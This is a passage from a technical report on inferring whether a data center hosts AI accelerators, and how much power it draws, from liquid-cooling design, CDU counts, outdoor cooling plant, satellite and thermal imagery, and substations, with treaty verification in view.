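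Builders start using this arrangement at densities well below those that require it. Schneider Electric's 3.8 MW template has liquid-cooled racks of 73 kW, and current AI racks reach about 250 kW. ASHRAE describes direct-to-chip cooling as the emerging standard for AI and supercomputing, and expects it to scale to racks of 3 MW.

The size of the main water pipes is poor evidence of how a hall is cooled, because the flow depends on how much the water warms up. Chilled water in an air-cooled hall warms by about 6°C, from 7°C to 13°C, and needs a flow of 2.4 liters per minute per kilowatt. Water serving coolant distribution units (CDUs) often warms by 10°C and needs only 1.4 liters per minute per kilowatt. A conventional hall can therefore have larger water mains than an AI hall of the same power. The pipes' routes are more informative. In an air-cooled hall, the mains end at air handlers along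 the walls. In a direct-to-chip hall, smaller pipes continue above or below the rows and branch off at every rack. At Lenovo's maximum flow of 177 liters per minute, a GB300 rack would need a branch about 4 or 5 cm across.

Design documents and purchase records can also show that racks are liquid-cooled. To protect against leaks, ASHRAE recommends moisture-sensing cables under every rack and manifold, automatic shut-off valves, and trenches or sloped floors to drain spills. Electrical schedules may list circuit breakers with shunt trips, which Schneider Electric offers so that a leak detector can cut power to a single liquid-cooled rack. Purchase records may list manifolds, quick-disconnect couplings and a coolant of 75% water and 25% propylene glycol, often written PG25. Glycol alone is weaker evidence, because it also protects outdoor pipes from freezing. The *AI Reference Design #020*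 (2024) from Vertiv, which makes power and cooling equipment, has 30% glycol in its chillers.

Floor loading is a weaker sign. ASHRAE puts the weight of an AI rack at 3,300 pounds (1.5 tonnes), or about 2 tonnes per square meter on a footprint of 0.6 by 1.2 m. Most large AI data centers therefore have reinforced concrete slabs without a raised floor. But racks full of hard drives are also heavy, and conventional halls with fan walls don't need raised floors either.

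Some liquid-cooled halls have no facility water at the racks. A liquid-to-air CDU takes heat from the chips and blows it into the room, where ordinary air handlers remove it. Supermicro (2025) offers such units for the GB200 rack, with capacities of 180 and 240 kW. Vertiv's *AI Reference Design #027* (2025), for the GB300, includes an option in which nine CDUs pass their heat to refrigerant instead of water. CDUs can also be out of sight. Schneider Electric puts some of its water-connected units in a service hallway, and small CDUs can fit inside the racks.

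### How much of the heat the liquid takes

The liquid share is the fraction of a rack's heat that leaves in the coolant:

residual air heat = rack power × (1 − liquid share)

The liquid share in NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300, is high but well short of 100%, because systems before Rubin typically had cold plates only on their GPUs and CPUs (Mitchell, *NVIDIA's Rubin servers ditch fans for liquid cooling*, 2026). ASHRAE gives a liquid share of 85% for the GB200. Schneider Electric's *7392 kW, Tier III, ANSI, Chilled Water, Liquid-Cooled AI Clusters (NVIDIA GB200)* (2025), a template for a hall with 48 of these racks, specifies 87%.

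Liquid removes 72% of the heat in Vertiv's GB200 design. This share differs from the others mostly because it covers a whole pod, including storage and network racks that use only air. Each pod has eight AI racks of 130 kW and 112 kW of other equipment. The liquid takes 832 kW, which is 80% of the AI racks' 1,040 kW. The distinction between rack and pod figures also matters for AMD's Helios, for which Motivair (2026), Schneider's liquid-cooling subsidiary, gives a share of 84% per rack.

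| Hall design | AI rack power | Liquid share, AI racks | Residual air heat per AI rack | Liquid share, whole hall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB200, Vertiv | 130 kW | 80% | 26 kW | 72% |
| GB200, Schneider Electric | 132 kW | 87% | 17 kW | 75% |
| GB300, Vertiv | 142 kW | 85% | 21 kW | 77% |
| Helios, Motivair | 246 kW | 84% | 39 kW | 79% |

As rack power rises, even a small share of heat left in the air becomes a large amount. A Helios rack leaves 39 kW in the air, which is close to ASHRAE's limit for an entire air-cooled rack.

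NVIDIA removed the fans in its Rubin generation. According to Parker's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* (2026), liquid cools every chip and networking component, entering at 45°C and leaving at about 55°C. HPE's Cray EX supercomputers already had fanless, liquid-cooled racks, although Parker, writing for NVIDIA, calls Rubin a world first for 100% liquid cooling. A Rubin rack still warms the room slightly through its hot surfaces. With about 9 square meters exposed and some 20°C warmer than the room, it would lose around 2 kW this way, less than 1% of its heat.

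This change has a large effect on the number of air handlers a hall needs. In Schneider Electric's GB200 hall, the 48 AI racks release 824 kW of heat into the air, and another 48 racks of network equipment, at 22 kW each, add 1,056 kW. Six fan walls, one of them a spare, handle the total of 1,880 kW, so each must be able to remove at least 376 kW. If ordinary servers used all of the hall's 7.4 MW of IT power, it would need 21 fan walls of that size. If Rubin racks replaced the GB200s and the network racks stayed the same, four would be enough, even though the hall's IT power would rise to about 12 MW.

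Comparing the air-handling capacity with the IT power is more useful than counting machines:

air share = air-handling capacity without spares / IT power

This ratio is at least 100% in a conventional hall. It is about 25% in the GB200 hall and would be about 9% with Rubin racks, or lower if the supporting racks were also liquid-cooled. The calculation should include the capacity of any rear doors. Motivair's Helios hall needs seven fan walls without rear doors and two with them, although the racks produce the same heat.

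The ratio works best in halls built for their present equipment, because a converted hall may keep its old air handlers. Schneider Electric's 3.8 MW template shows three ways to add an AI cluster to an existing room, using air cooling, liquid-to-air CDUs or water-connected CDUs. All three have six fan walls, so the number of fan walls doesn't distinguish them.

Visitors can use the fronts of the servers to help tell the two generations apart. Air-cooled and partly liquid-cooled servers have perforated fronts, while Rubin servers have sealed panels. Fans can make a traditional hall louder than 85 decibels. A Rubin row has no server fans and needs no cold aisle, and the air around it can be as warm as a summer day. Nearby storage or network racks may still be noisy, so the whole hall may not be quiet.

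Immersion cooling can also remove all of the heat without fans. It is easy to recognize from its horizontal tanks, hoists for lifting out servers, and bulk deliveries of special fluid. ASHRAE reports that some designers consider immersion an option above 200 kW per rack, but most doubt that it will develop fast enough to be widely adopted. Rubin and Helios racks have now passed 200 kW using cold plates. A hall full of tanks is therefore unusual for current AI hardware, and cryptocurrency mining is a serious alternative explanation.

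### Why water temperature says more than pipes

The temperature of the supply water is a better clue to how the racks are cooled than the presence of water pipes. Almost every large data center has pipes, and an air-cooled hall may have more of them than a liquid-cooled one. Air handlers fed with 36°C water can't cool air below 36°C, which is too warm for nearly all conventional halls. ASHRAE recommends 18 to 27°C for the air entering servers, though some cloud companies run theirs above 30°C. Cold plates can use 36°C water because the chips beneath them are hotter still.

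ASHRAE classifies liquid-cooled equipment by the warmest facility water it can accept. Older documents identify the classes by number, and Engineered Systems' *ASHRAE Creates Five Categories for Liquid-Cooled Datacom Environments* lists their ranges as starting at 2°C. Upsite's *Major Changes to ASHRAE's Fifth Edition of Thermal Guidelines* explains that ASHRAE later renamed the classes after their upper limits and added W40 because several manufacturers were designing equipment for water at about 40°C.

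| Class | Older name | Warmest facility water | Supply temperature that falls within it |
|---|---|---|---|
| W17 | W1 | 17°C | 7°C, traditional air handlers |
| W27 | W2 | 27°C | 23°C, fan walls in Schneider Electric's GB200 hall |
| W32 | W3 | 32°C | 31°C, CDUs for Schneider Electric's 73 kW racks |
| W40 | None | 40°C | 36°C, CDUs for Helios; 37°C, CDUs for GB200 |
| W45 | W4 | 45°C | 41°C, CDUs supplying coolant at 45°C |
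| W+ | W5 | Above 45°C | Few products |

A class describes the water temperatures that equipment tolerates, so a W45 server can run on much cooler water. The supply temperature on the cooling plant's design drawings is better evidence. An analyst must also check which circuit that temperature belongs to, because the coolant in the rack loop is typically warmer than the facility water by about 4°C (this difference is called the approach temperature). NVIDIA's widely quoted 45°C is ambiguous because Parker applies it to the coolant entering the rack, while ASHRAE's guidance applies it to the facility water. Many AI halls also have a second, cooler circuit for their air handlers.

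Warm water strongly suggests direct-to-chip cooling. Cold water is only weak evidence against it, because a designer adding a few AI racks to an old building may have no warmer supply. In one of Schneider Electric's converted rooms, for example, the CDUs for 73 kW AI racks use the same 20°C water as the fan walls.

### Sizing CDUs and working backwards

The number of CDUs depends on the heat in the liquid:

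number of CDUs = (racks × rack power × liquid share / capacity per CDU), rounded up, + spares

Motivair's Helios hall has 40 AI racks in two pods. Each pod has 20 racks at 246 kW each, and liquid carries 84% of the heat, so the liquid in one pod must carry 20 × 246 × 0.84 = 4,133 kW. The design uses MCDU-70 coolant distribution units. Motivair's *Coolant Distribution Units* rates the MCDU-70 at 2,500 kW when facility water arrives at 41°C and coolant leaves at 45°C. The Helios hall runs at 36°C and 40°C, the same 4°C gap, so the rating should roughly hold. Each pod therefore needs two working units (4,133 / 2,500 = 1.65). One spare brings the total to three, the number in Motivair's design.

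The flow rate is a second check. MSP Channel's *Schneider Electric debuts 2.5MW liquid cooling unit for data centres* gives a design standard of 1.5 liters per minute for each kilowatt, or 3,750 liters per minute at 2,500 kW. That matches the 991 US gallons per minute in Motivair's catalog.

Now suppose an analyst has only the equipment schedule, with three MCDU-70s marked N+1 and a floor plan showing 20 liquid-cooled racks. Two units do the work, so the highest load they can support is:

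highest rack power = working CDUs × capacity / (racks × liquid share)

= 2 × 2,500 / (20 × 0.84) = 298 kW

One working unit would have been enough for racks of up to 149 kW, so if the designer bought no more than necessary, the racks draw between 149 and 298 kW. That range includes the true figure of 246 kW and excludes a GB300 at its design power of 135 kW. Counting the spare as a working unit would have raised the upper limit to 446 kW. Not knowing the share of heat removed by liquid matters less, since assuming 100% instead of 84% lowers the upper limit from 298 to 250 kW.

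The choice of rating can cause a larger error. Motivair's catalog rates the same MCDU-70 at anywhere from 1,400 to 5,040 kW, because coolant that warms by more carries more heat at the same flow. At the lowest rating, the 20 racks appear to draw at most 167 kW each, which suggests the GB300 generation, while at the highest the limit is 600 kW, the figure for NVIDIA's planned Kyber rack. Similarly, Trane Technologies (2026) lists a "1 MW" unit that carries 1,004 kW when the coolant warms by 10°C and 1,350 kW when it warms by 13°C. A model name is therefore a poor basis for an estimate unless the coolant temperatures are also known.

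Small groups of racks also give loose limits on rack power. Vertiv's GB200 pod cools eight AI racks with two 1,368 kW CDUs, one of them a spare. With Vertiv's liquid share of 80%, the upper limit is 214 kW per rack, although the racks draw 130 kW. There is no useful lower limit, because even a small load needs one working unit. Combining several pods doesn't tighten these limits if each has its own spare and the same excess capacity.

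Schedules don't always mark which CDUs are spares. CDUs connected to a common pipe can usually back one another up, so it's reasonable to start by treating one unit in each such group as a spare. Spare pumps inside a CDU cabinet keep that cabinet running when a pump fails, so they aren't a reason to subtract a whole CDU.

### Which indoor signs point to accelerators

Most of these signs show only that a hall is dense or liquid-cooled, and supercomputers can be both. The most specific sign is a part made for one type of accelerator server, such as a cold plate shaped for a particular GPU board. An outsider will rarely get purchase records for such parts, but an inspector might. The order below is a judgement based on which other facilities use the same equipment, not on measured frequencies.

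| Rank | Indoor sign | Main alternative explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cold plates or manifolds for a named accelerator server | A test laboratory or a stock of spare parts |
| 2 | Many identical liquid-cooled racks above 100 kW, with matching CDUs | A supercomputer without accelerators |
| 3 | Sealed, fanless servers in upright racks | A supercomputer, sometimes an older one |
| 4 | Facility water at 36°C or warmer | A supercomputer, or a liquid-cooled hall designed to reuse its heat |
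| 5 | Air-handling capacity far below IT power | A supercomputer or immersion-cooled cryptocurrency mining |
| 6 | CDUs, coolant pipes and leak sensors at every rack | Rear doors, or a landlord preparing for future tenants |
| 7 | Rear doors or unusually wide hot aisles | Dense cloud or business servers |
| 8 | Concrete slab, fan walls, aisle containment or large water mains | Almost any large new data hall |

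## Sizing the outdoor cooling plant: chillers, dry coolers and cooling towers

Almost all of a rack's heat, whether it leaves in air or in liquid, ends up at machines on the roof or beside the building. An analyst who can't enter a hall can therefore count and measure these machines from above to get a usable estimate of the hall's power. The machines are much less useful for working out what kind of computer produced the heat.

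### What each machine looks like from above

Outdoor cooling machines usually have fans on top, which show up in satellite images as circles or dark holes. Backup generators are also rectangular and stand in rows, but they have no visible fans. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, recommends imagery with pixels of 50 cm or smaller for identifying equipment at large sites. Counting the fans on an air-cooled chiller requires pixels of about 30 cm.

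| Machine | Appearance from above | Common confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling tower | Blocks in a row, each with a few very large fans | A dry cooler with large fans |
| Air-cooled chiller | A long box with many small fans in a grid | A dry cooler with small fans |
| Dry cooler | Banks of radiators under rows of fans, large or small | Either of the above |
| Water-cooled chiller | Usually indoors and out of sight | A site that seems to have no chillers |
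| Backup generator | A thin box without fans, sometimes with an exhaust stack | A chiller, in a blurred image |

Dry coolers are the hardest to identify because the compressor that distinguishes an air-cooled chiller is hard to see under the fans or in a cabinet at one end. An angled drone photograph may show it, and a permit or purchase order that lists refrigerant would confirm that the unit is a chiller. Water use is a good check for cooling towers. Parker gives about 2.6 million gallons per megawatt per year for a conventional plant with towers and almost none for dry coolers. A 100 MW site with towers would use about 260 million gallons a year, enough to appear in a water utility's plans. Working towers also often give off visible mist in cold weather.

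A water-cooled chiller passes its heat to a second water circuit, which runs outdoors to cooling towers or dry coolers, so an analyst sees only the towers or coolers. Some buildings, including those of Amazon's standard design, have no obvious outdoor fans.

### From fans to megawatts

Epoch AI built its cooling model from the specifications of hundreds of products. Epoch AI found that the heat a machine can remove is closely related to the number of fans, their diameter and the floor area of the whole unit. It uses one regression for air-cooled chillers, based on the number of fans, and a different model for cooling towers. Once an analyst has a capacity for each unit, two formulas do the rest:

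IT power = capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead covers the heat of power supplies and lighting, so it is above 1. It is below the peak PUE because some of the site's electricity, such as the power that drives outdoor fans, never heats the building.

Peak PUE is a site's maximum total power divided by its maximum IT power, whereas ordinary PUE is an average over months or a year. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for large cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else unless it has better evidence. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts the typical ratio at about 1.3. These figures are well above Google's 2025 average of 1.09, mainly because cooling takes more power on hot days. *Maximizing Compute Capacity in AI Data Centers* (Ren, Islam and Wierman, 2026) presents a simulation of an efficient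 liquid-cooled AI data center without evaporative cooling. Its annual PUE is below 1.05 but often exceeds 1.15 in the hottest hours. The paper also cites a technology company's finding that evaporative cooling in central Europe lowers peak PUE from 1.35 to 1.10. The choice between towers and dry equipment can therefore affect peak PUE as much as the type of owner, on which Epoch AI bases its default.

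Suppose an image shows 80 air-cooled chillers and the regression gives a capacity of 1.5 MW for each, or 120 MW in total. Dividing by a cooling overhead of 1.15 gives an IT power of 104 MW. The facility power is then 125 MW if the owner is a large cloud company and 146 MW if it isn't.

That calculation assumes that none of the chillers are spares. If 16 of the 80 are spares, the estimated IT power drops to 83 MW. Spares are hard to spot even in an image that shows which fans are turning, because operators often run all their machines at part load instead of leaving some idle.

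An analyst should add up the capacities of only the machines that release heat into the outdoor air. A water-cooled chiller passes its heat to cooling towers, so adding both capacities would count the same heat twice. The cooling towers and air-cooled chillers at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis both release heat outdoors, so an analyst can add their capacities.

### The Omaha check

At one building of Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 m across. Its model gave a capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 15 MW per fan. A permit gives the water flow through the towers as 144,480 gallons per minute. By an industry convention, 3 gallons per minute correspond to one cooling tower ton, a unit equal to 15,000 BTU per hour or 4,396 watts:

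144,480 / 3 = 48,160 tons

48,160 × 4,396 W = 211.7 MW

The two results differ by less than 1%, which is good evidence that fan size and number predict a tower's nominal capacity. But neither figure is a measurement of heat, because the convention assumes that the water cools by 10°F (5.6°C) in the tower. If it cooled by 15°F, the same flow would carry 318 MW.

The check also does not give IT power, which most users of the method want. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts each finished building at 79 MW of IT power, only 38% of the 210.5 MW of heat that the towers at one building can reject. Dividing the tower capacity by a cooling overhead of 1.15 would have given 183 MW, more than twice as much. Epoch AI also drew on regulatory filings and other evidence for this site. Spare towers could explain part of the gap, as could an allowance for humid days or for denser racks later. If the towers serve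 chillers, they must also remove the compressors' heat, but that would typically add only about a fifth to the heat load.

### How large the errors are

Epoch AI's own analysis suggests that 80% of its IT power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 100 MW, the true value therefore has an 80% chance of being between roughly 71 and 140 MW.

The evidence for this figure is encouraging but limited. In the two cases where Epoch AI learned the actual cooling capacity, its estimates were almost exact. At other sites it had less direct references, such as IT power estimated from the number of chips, and the model's results were between 77% and 118% of the reference values. But Epoch AI had adjusted the model using the same reference data, so errors at new sites are likely to be larger. The Federation of American Scientists reports that Epoch AI's estimates for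 Colossus ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published capacity of 300 MW.

Estimates based on product specifications can be off by even more, up to a factor of two in either direction, because a cooling machine's capacity depends on how the operator runs it. A dry cooler removes heat roughly in proportion to the temperature difference between the water entering it and the outdoor air. If the water enters at 51°C, the difference is 16°C on a 35°C day and 36°C on a 15°C day, so the same machine can remove more than twice as much heat on the cooler day. Capacity also depends on fan speed, which an ordinary satellite image doesn't show.

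Misidentifying the machines can cause a much bigger error. When Epoch AI first analyzed Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, it mistook the large fans beside the building for cooling towers. Its cooling tower model gave 1.5 GW, which it recognized as unrealistic for a building of that size. It later learned that the machines were air-cooled condensers, which don't evaporate water. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now gives the first building's IT power as 369 MW, about a quarter of the mistaken figure.

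A rough airflow calculation would also have exposed the mistake. *Inside the world's most powerful AI datacenter* (Microsoft, 2025) describes hot water flowing to cooling "fins" on each side of the building, where 172 fans, each 20 feet (6.1 m) across, cool it in a closed loop. By that description, the machines are dry coolers. Each fan sweeps an area of 29 square meters, so at an assumed air speed of 7 m/s it moves about 200 cubic meters per second. Warming that much air by 1°C takes about 240 kW. At 369 MW, each fan handles 2.1 MW and the air warms by about 9°C, which is reasonable. At 1.5 GW, the air would have to warm by 36°C. On a 35°C day it would leave at 71°C, hotter than the water heating it. Cooling towers can handle far more heat per fan because evaporation removes most of the heat. Evaporating one liter of water absorbs about 2,400 kJ, about 200 times as much as warming a cubic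 meter of air by 10°C.

Sources disagree about Fairwater's size, even with the machines correctly identified. CRN's *Microsoft Unveils 'World's Most Powerful AI Datacenter,' President Brad Smith Says* reports county filings with 194.4 MW of data halls in one building and 43.2 MW in another. SynMax's *Thermal Confirms Load at Microsoft's Fairwater MKE04* (2026), from a company that monitors energy sites with satellites and drones, lists 72 and 42 MW for the first two halls. These figures may refer to different stages or parts of the site. They are a poor basis for fine-tuning a cooling model, but any of them would have ruled out 1.5 GW.

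### Where the AI label comes from

None of these calculations depends on what the computers do. The three features that Epoch AI looks for in an image (cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation) don't distinguish AI halls from conventional ones either. SemiAnalysis describes chillers and cooling towers as main components of ordinary colocation data centers.

Epoch AI defines an AI data center by its computing hardware, such as GPUs or TPUs, not its cooling. It finds sites through company announcements, news reports and its own earlier research, and mostly includes those that opened in 2024 or later because they are more likely to be built for AI. It then assumes which chips a site uses based on the owner and opening date. For a Google site operating in early 2026, it assumes a mix of sixth- and seventh-generation TPUs. For a Microsoft site operating by the second quarter of 2025,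 it assumes NVIDIA's B200.

A treaty inspector can't use this method on an undeclared site, because the inspector may not know the owner or the opening date. Knowing the owner isn't always enough, either. While looking for one of Meta's Prometheus sites in New Albany, Ohio, Epoch AI found Amazon and Microsoft sites in the same business park. An analyst needs evidence besides the cooling plant to decide what those Amazon and Microsoft sites contain.

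*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also concludes that satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other data centers, though it says cooling may be key to telling data centers from other industrial buildings.

### What 45°C water changes outdoors

The type of cooling machine might help distinguish an AI data center from a conventional one, even though the amount of cooling doesn't. Liquid-cooled racks can use warm water, which makes it possible to do without chillers.

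In practice, a dry cooler can only bring water to within a few degrees of the outdoor temperature, and the CDU adds a few degrees more. The hottest weather in which dry coolers can do the job alone is therefore:

warmest outdoor air = coolant temperature − CDU margin − dry cooler margin

With margins of 4°C for the CDU and 5°C for the dry cooler, a system with 45°C coolant can run without chillers in outdoor air of up to 45 − 4 − 5 = 36°C. With 30°C coolant, the limit is 21°C. On a 35°C day, the 45°C system needs no chillers, but the 30°C system needs them however large its dry coolers are, because even a perfect dry cooler can't cool water below the outdoor air temperature.

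The table applies the same 5°C margin to the supply temperatures of several kinds of hall. On a 35°C day, the dry coolers would deliver water at 40°C. The last column gives the further cooling that chillers would have to provide.

| Use of the water | Facility water | Warmest outdoor air for dry coolers alone | Extra cooling on a 35°C day |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDUs supplying coolant at 45°C | 41°C | 36°C | None |
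| CDUs for GB200 racks, Schneider Electric | 37°C | 32°C | 3°C |
| CDUs for Helios racks, Motivair | 36°C | 31°C | 4°C |
| CDUs supplying coolant at 30°C | 26°C | 21°C | 14°C |
| Fan walls in Schneider Electric's GB200 hall | 23°C | 18°C | 17°C |
| Traditional air handlers | 7°C | 2°C | 33°C |

If "45°C" means the facility water temperature, the CDU margin does not apply and the limit rises to 40°C, as in Masanet's example.

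How much these differences matter depends on climate. Parker contrasts the Scottish Highlands with Phoenix, Arizona, where summer afternoons regularly exceed 40°C and even the most tolerant racks in the table would need chillers for part of the year. Climate also affects the number of dry coolers needed. Water returning to the plant at 51°C is 26°C hotter than the outside air where the hottest day reaches 25°C, but only 16°C hotter where it reaches 35°C. The hotter site needs about 60% more dry coolers for the same racks, so the number of fans per megawatt doesn't identify the hardware either.

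Cooling towers are limited instead by the wet-bulb temperature, the lowest that evaporation can reach. At 35°C and 30% humidity, it is about 22°C. A tower that cools water to within 4°C of that limit delivers it at 26°C, just cold enough for coolant at 30°C. At 60% humidity, the wet-bulb temperature is about 28°C, so the plant also needs a chiller. Towers can therefore serve almost any kind of hall, and Google uses them for TPUs in Omaha. NC State University researchers model liquid-cooled data centers with chillers and towers, towers alone, or dry coolers alone, depending on the coolant temperature.

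### Why operators keep their chillers

In January 2026, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that with Vera Rubin racks cooled by water at 45°C, "no water chillers are necessary for data centers". *Next-gen GPUs may not need chillers — but data centers do* (2026), by the data center certifier Uptime Institute, reports that shares in some chiller makers fell by as much as 10% within hours. Huang is right about the racks in most climates, but operators are still likely to install chillers.

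One reason is that operators have preferred to run GPUs somewhat cooler to get the highest clock speeds, according to Alex Cordovil of the market research firm Dell'Oro Group, who was interviewed for Fierce Network's *Supercomputers can stay chill with hot water says Nvidia*. He also expects chillers to remain as insurance against heat waves. The use of warm water is not new either. According to the same article, an NVIDIA engineer told a conference in 2024 that 45°C water meant "a dry cooler everywhere in the world".

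Operators also worry that a building designed around 45°C coolant may not suit later chips that need it colder, since a cooling plant can outlast several generations of hardware. Artman (2025), an engineer at AMD, said data center operators and chip makers were aligning on 30°C as a long-term coolant temperature. Vertiv gives the same reason for this choice, saying that GPUs require colder coolant as they become more powerful and that the trend levels off at about 30°C. By the calculation above, a site with 30°C coolant needs chillers or towers whenever the outdoor air is warmer than about 21°C, as it is on most summer afternoons in much of the world.

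Residual air heat is another reason, because removing it takes colder water. Daikin Applied's design for Vera Rubin halls, described in Climate Control News' *60MW cooling blueprint* (2026), supports 60 MW of IT load, with liquid removing 92% of the heat and air 8%. A warm circuit serves the CDUs, and a separate cold circuit serves the air-cooling units. Dry coolers provide all the cooling in cool weather. In warmer weather they precool the water and water-cooled chillers cool it further. On the hottest days, the chillers can provide all the cooling.

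Chillers that only remove the last few degrees are called trim chillers, and their size depends heavily on the coolant temperature. Suppose Daikin's design supplies its CDUs with 41°C water, which returns at 51°C. On a 38°C day, the dry coolers can bring the water down to 43°C, or 8 of the necessary 10 degrees. The chillers then have to remove the remaining fifth of the 55 MW in the liquid, or 11 MW, plus nearly 5 MW from the cold circuit, which makes 16 MW in all. If the operator chose coolant at 30°C instead, the water would return at about 36°C. Because that is colder than the outdoor air, the dry coolers couldn't cool it directly, and the same racks would need chillers that could remove all 60 MW, nearly four times as much.

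An operator who wants protection from heat waves may install more than the minimum. Parker quotes NVIDIA's head of data center cooling as saying that some climates might require chillers for about 1% of the year, or 88 hours. A chiller that runs for 88 hours takes up as much space as one that runs all year, and an image doesn't show how often a chiller runs. Manufacturers evidently still expect to sell chillers. Joshi (2026), in *Johnson Controls Publishes Air-Cooled Chiller Blueprint for Gigawatt-Scale AI Data Centers*, describes a guide to AI sites with air-cooled chillers, which followed one for water-cooled chillers in February.

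### Whether dry coolers are becoming a marker

A large site with dry coolers and no chillers at all, in a place with 35°C summers, almost certainly uses warm water for cooling. That makes it an AI hall, a supercomputer or a liquid-cooled cryptocurrency mine. Sprays that wet the air entering a dry cooler can lower the water temperature further, so an analyst should check for a water supply before relying on the temperature limit.

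Few AI halls fit that description yet. NVIDIA reported Vera Rubin racks running at several cloud companies in July 2026, so most existing AI halls date from earlier generations. Daikin doesn't expect to sell the dry cooler in its design until the second half of 2027. Suppose 10% of large AI halls in hot regions have no chillers, compared with 1% of other large halls. The likelihood ratio for AI would be 10 at a site without chillers and 0.90 / 0.99, or about 0.9, at a site with them, so finding chillers would be only weak evidence against AI. These percentages are invented, but the absence of chillers is probably much stronger evidence for AI than their presence is against it.

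Satellite images alone seldom establish that a site has no chillers. Fairwater's visible equipment is fans and radiators, yet Microsoft says the world's second-largest water-cooled chiller plant supports the site. CRN describes county filings that place a chiller room and a pump room in a separate utility building. Cordovil points out that most vendors also sell chillers that can switch to free cooling, in which outdoor air removes the heat while the compressors are off. These machines act as dry coolers in winter and chillers in summer, and conventional halls can use them too.

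A field of dry coolers seen only from above is therefore weak evidence of an AI hall, with a likelihood ratio of perhaps 2 in a hot climate and closer to 1 in a cold one. It becomes moderately strong evidence when permits or equipment lists show that the site has no chillers, or only enough for a small part of its load. Dry coolers should become stronger evidence as halls designed for 45°C water open, unless the 30°C guideline prevails.

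Comparing the cooling plants of buildings on one campus may be more useful than identifying the type of plant at any one of them. At Fairwater, Microsoft cools over 90% of the capacity with the closed liquid loop and the remaining traditional servers with outdoor air. SynMax describes one hall with a large array of fans and a longer hall with units along its side. An analyst who knew that both halls belonged to a single AI project could reasonably guess that the hall with the array holds the accelerators.

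Chiller counts have never identified AI halls, and they are becoming a less reliable measure of power. In a plant like Daikin's, trim chillers may cover anywhere from a quarter of the load to all of it. Counting the dry coolers there gives a better estimate of power, because all the heat passes through them on its way outdoors.

### What thermal imagery adds

Visible cooling equipment shows how much power a site could use, but it is sometimes installed long before the site starts operating. The cooling equipment at Fairwater's first building looked complete in September 2025, nearly seven months before the date Epoch AI gives for the start of operation. Thermal cameras, which record infrared radiation from warm surfaces, can show whether the equipment is releasing heat.

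SynMax flew a drone with a thermal camera over Fairwater on August 20, 2026. Parts of the array beside one hall, and some of the pipes feeding it, were clearly warmer than the surrounding fans. Other parts of the array were close to the outdoor temperature. SynMax concluded that the hall was running at partial load. An industry database still listed it as under construction, although Microsoft had announced in June that the first facility was fully operational. The midday sun had warmed roofs and concrete, which made the contrast harder to see. A night flight would avoid this.

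The neighboring hall gave no strong thermal signal, even though Microsoft's announcement covered it too. Its cooling units are on the side of the building, so no large warm surface faces an overhead camera. A cold roof is therefore poor evidence that a hall is idle unless the analyst knows where the hall releases its heat.

Thermal satellite images have improved but remain far coarser than drone images. Friedland (2025) shows a data center in Atlanta in free public data from Landsat 8, whose thermal sensor has pixels about 100 m across. At that resolution, a building fills only a few pixels and individual chillers can't be made out. HotSat-2, a satellite run by the British company SatVu, has a resolution of 3.5 m and began commercial operations in June 2026, according to SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026). That is enough resolution to distinguish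 rows of chillers, though one of Fairwater's fans would cover less than two pixels in each direction.

HotSat-2 is better suited to comparing machines than to measuring their heat. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) explains that the satellite's sensor works at wavelengths of about 3.7 to 5 micrometers. Measuring the absolute temperature of the sea surface requires two channels near 11 and 12 micrometers to correct for water vapor in the air, and satellites with those channels produce much coarser images. A similar difficulty probably applies on land. An image can show that half the chillers are warm, but calculating their heat output in megawatts would also require knowing the airflow.

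In SatVu's (2025) 3.5 m thermal image of a data center in Rockdale, Texas, active chillers and transformers stand out from dormant ones. The site is a bitcoin mine, and *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* gives its consumption as 700 MW. A thermal image can therefore show a very large, busy, well-cooled computing site that contains no AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests looking for buildings that stay within a narrow temperature range all day because their chips run constantly, but bitcoin mines and many conventional data centers would also pass that test.

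Even without a thermal sensor, analysts can sometimes tell that a cooling plant is running. Many satellites record the colors of an image at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan leaves colored fringes. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* cites such fringes on many of the cooling fans, along with cars parked at the entrances, as strong evidence that two buildings were operating.

An inspector's choice of sensor also depends on access. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend satellites as a first filter for sites of at least 10,000 H100-equivalents, since they need no permission from the country being observed. Drones and aircraft can resolve details of a few centimeters and view the sides of buildings, where they could detect equipment like that of Fairwater's second hall. But a government can refuse to let them fly. Smaller sites may have no distinctive cooling equipment that satellites,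 drones or aircraft could detect.

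## Reading the electrical design

A site's electrical equipment gives a second estimate of its power, largely independent of the estimate from the cooling plant. The equipment near the fence depends almost entirely on how many megawatts the site needs. Closer to the racks, the design also depends on how much power each rack draws, and a few parts inside the rack depend on the accelerators.

### Substations and transformers

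Large campuses usually take power from transmission lines at 138 to 345 kV. A typical substation transformer has a rating of 50 to 100 megavolt-amperes (MVA), according to Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball (2024), in *Datacenter Anatomy Part 1*. Multiplying by the power factor converts MVA to megawatts:

substation capacity = working transformers × MVA rating × power factor

A 150 MW campus might have three 80 MVA transformers, one of them a spare. At a power factor of 0.95, the two working units can supply 2 × 80 × 0.95 = 152 MW. Counting all three would give 228 MW. As with chillers, an image can't show which one is the spare.

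Utility filings and transformer nameplates give the transformers' ratings. Epoch AI describes American substations as gray slabs with boxes and cables on top, while Chinese ones often sit inside a rectangular building with cables coming out. A substation's capacity is only an upper limit on the present load, because the owner may have sized it for later buildings. A new site may have no substation yet, since some AI campuses start on their own gas turbines and connect to the grid later.

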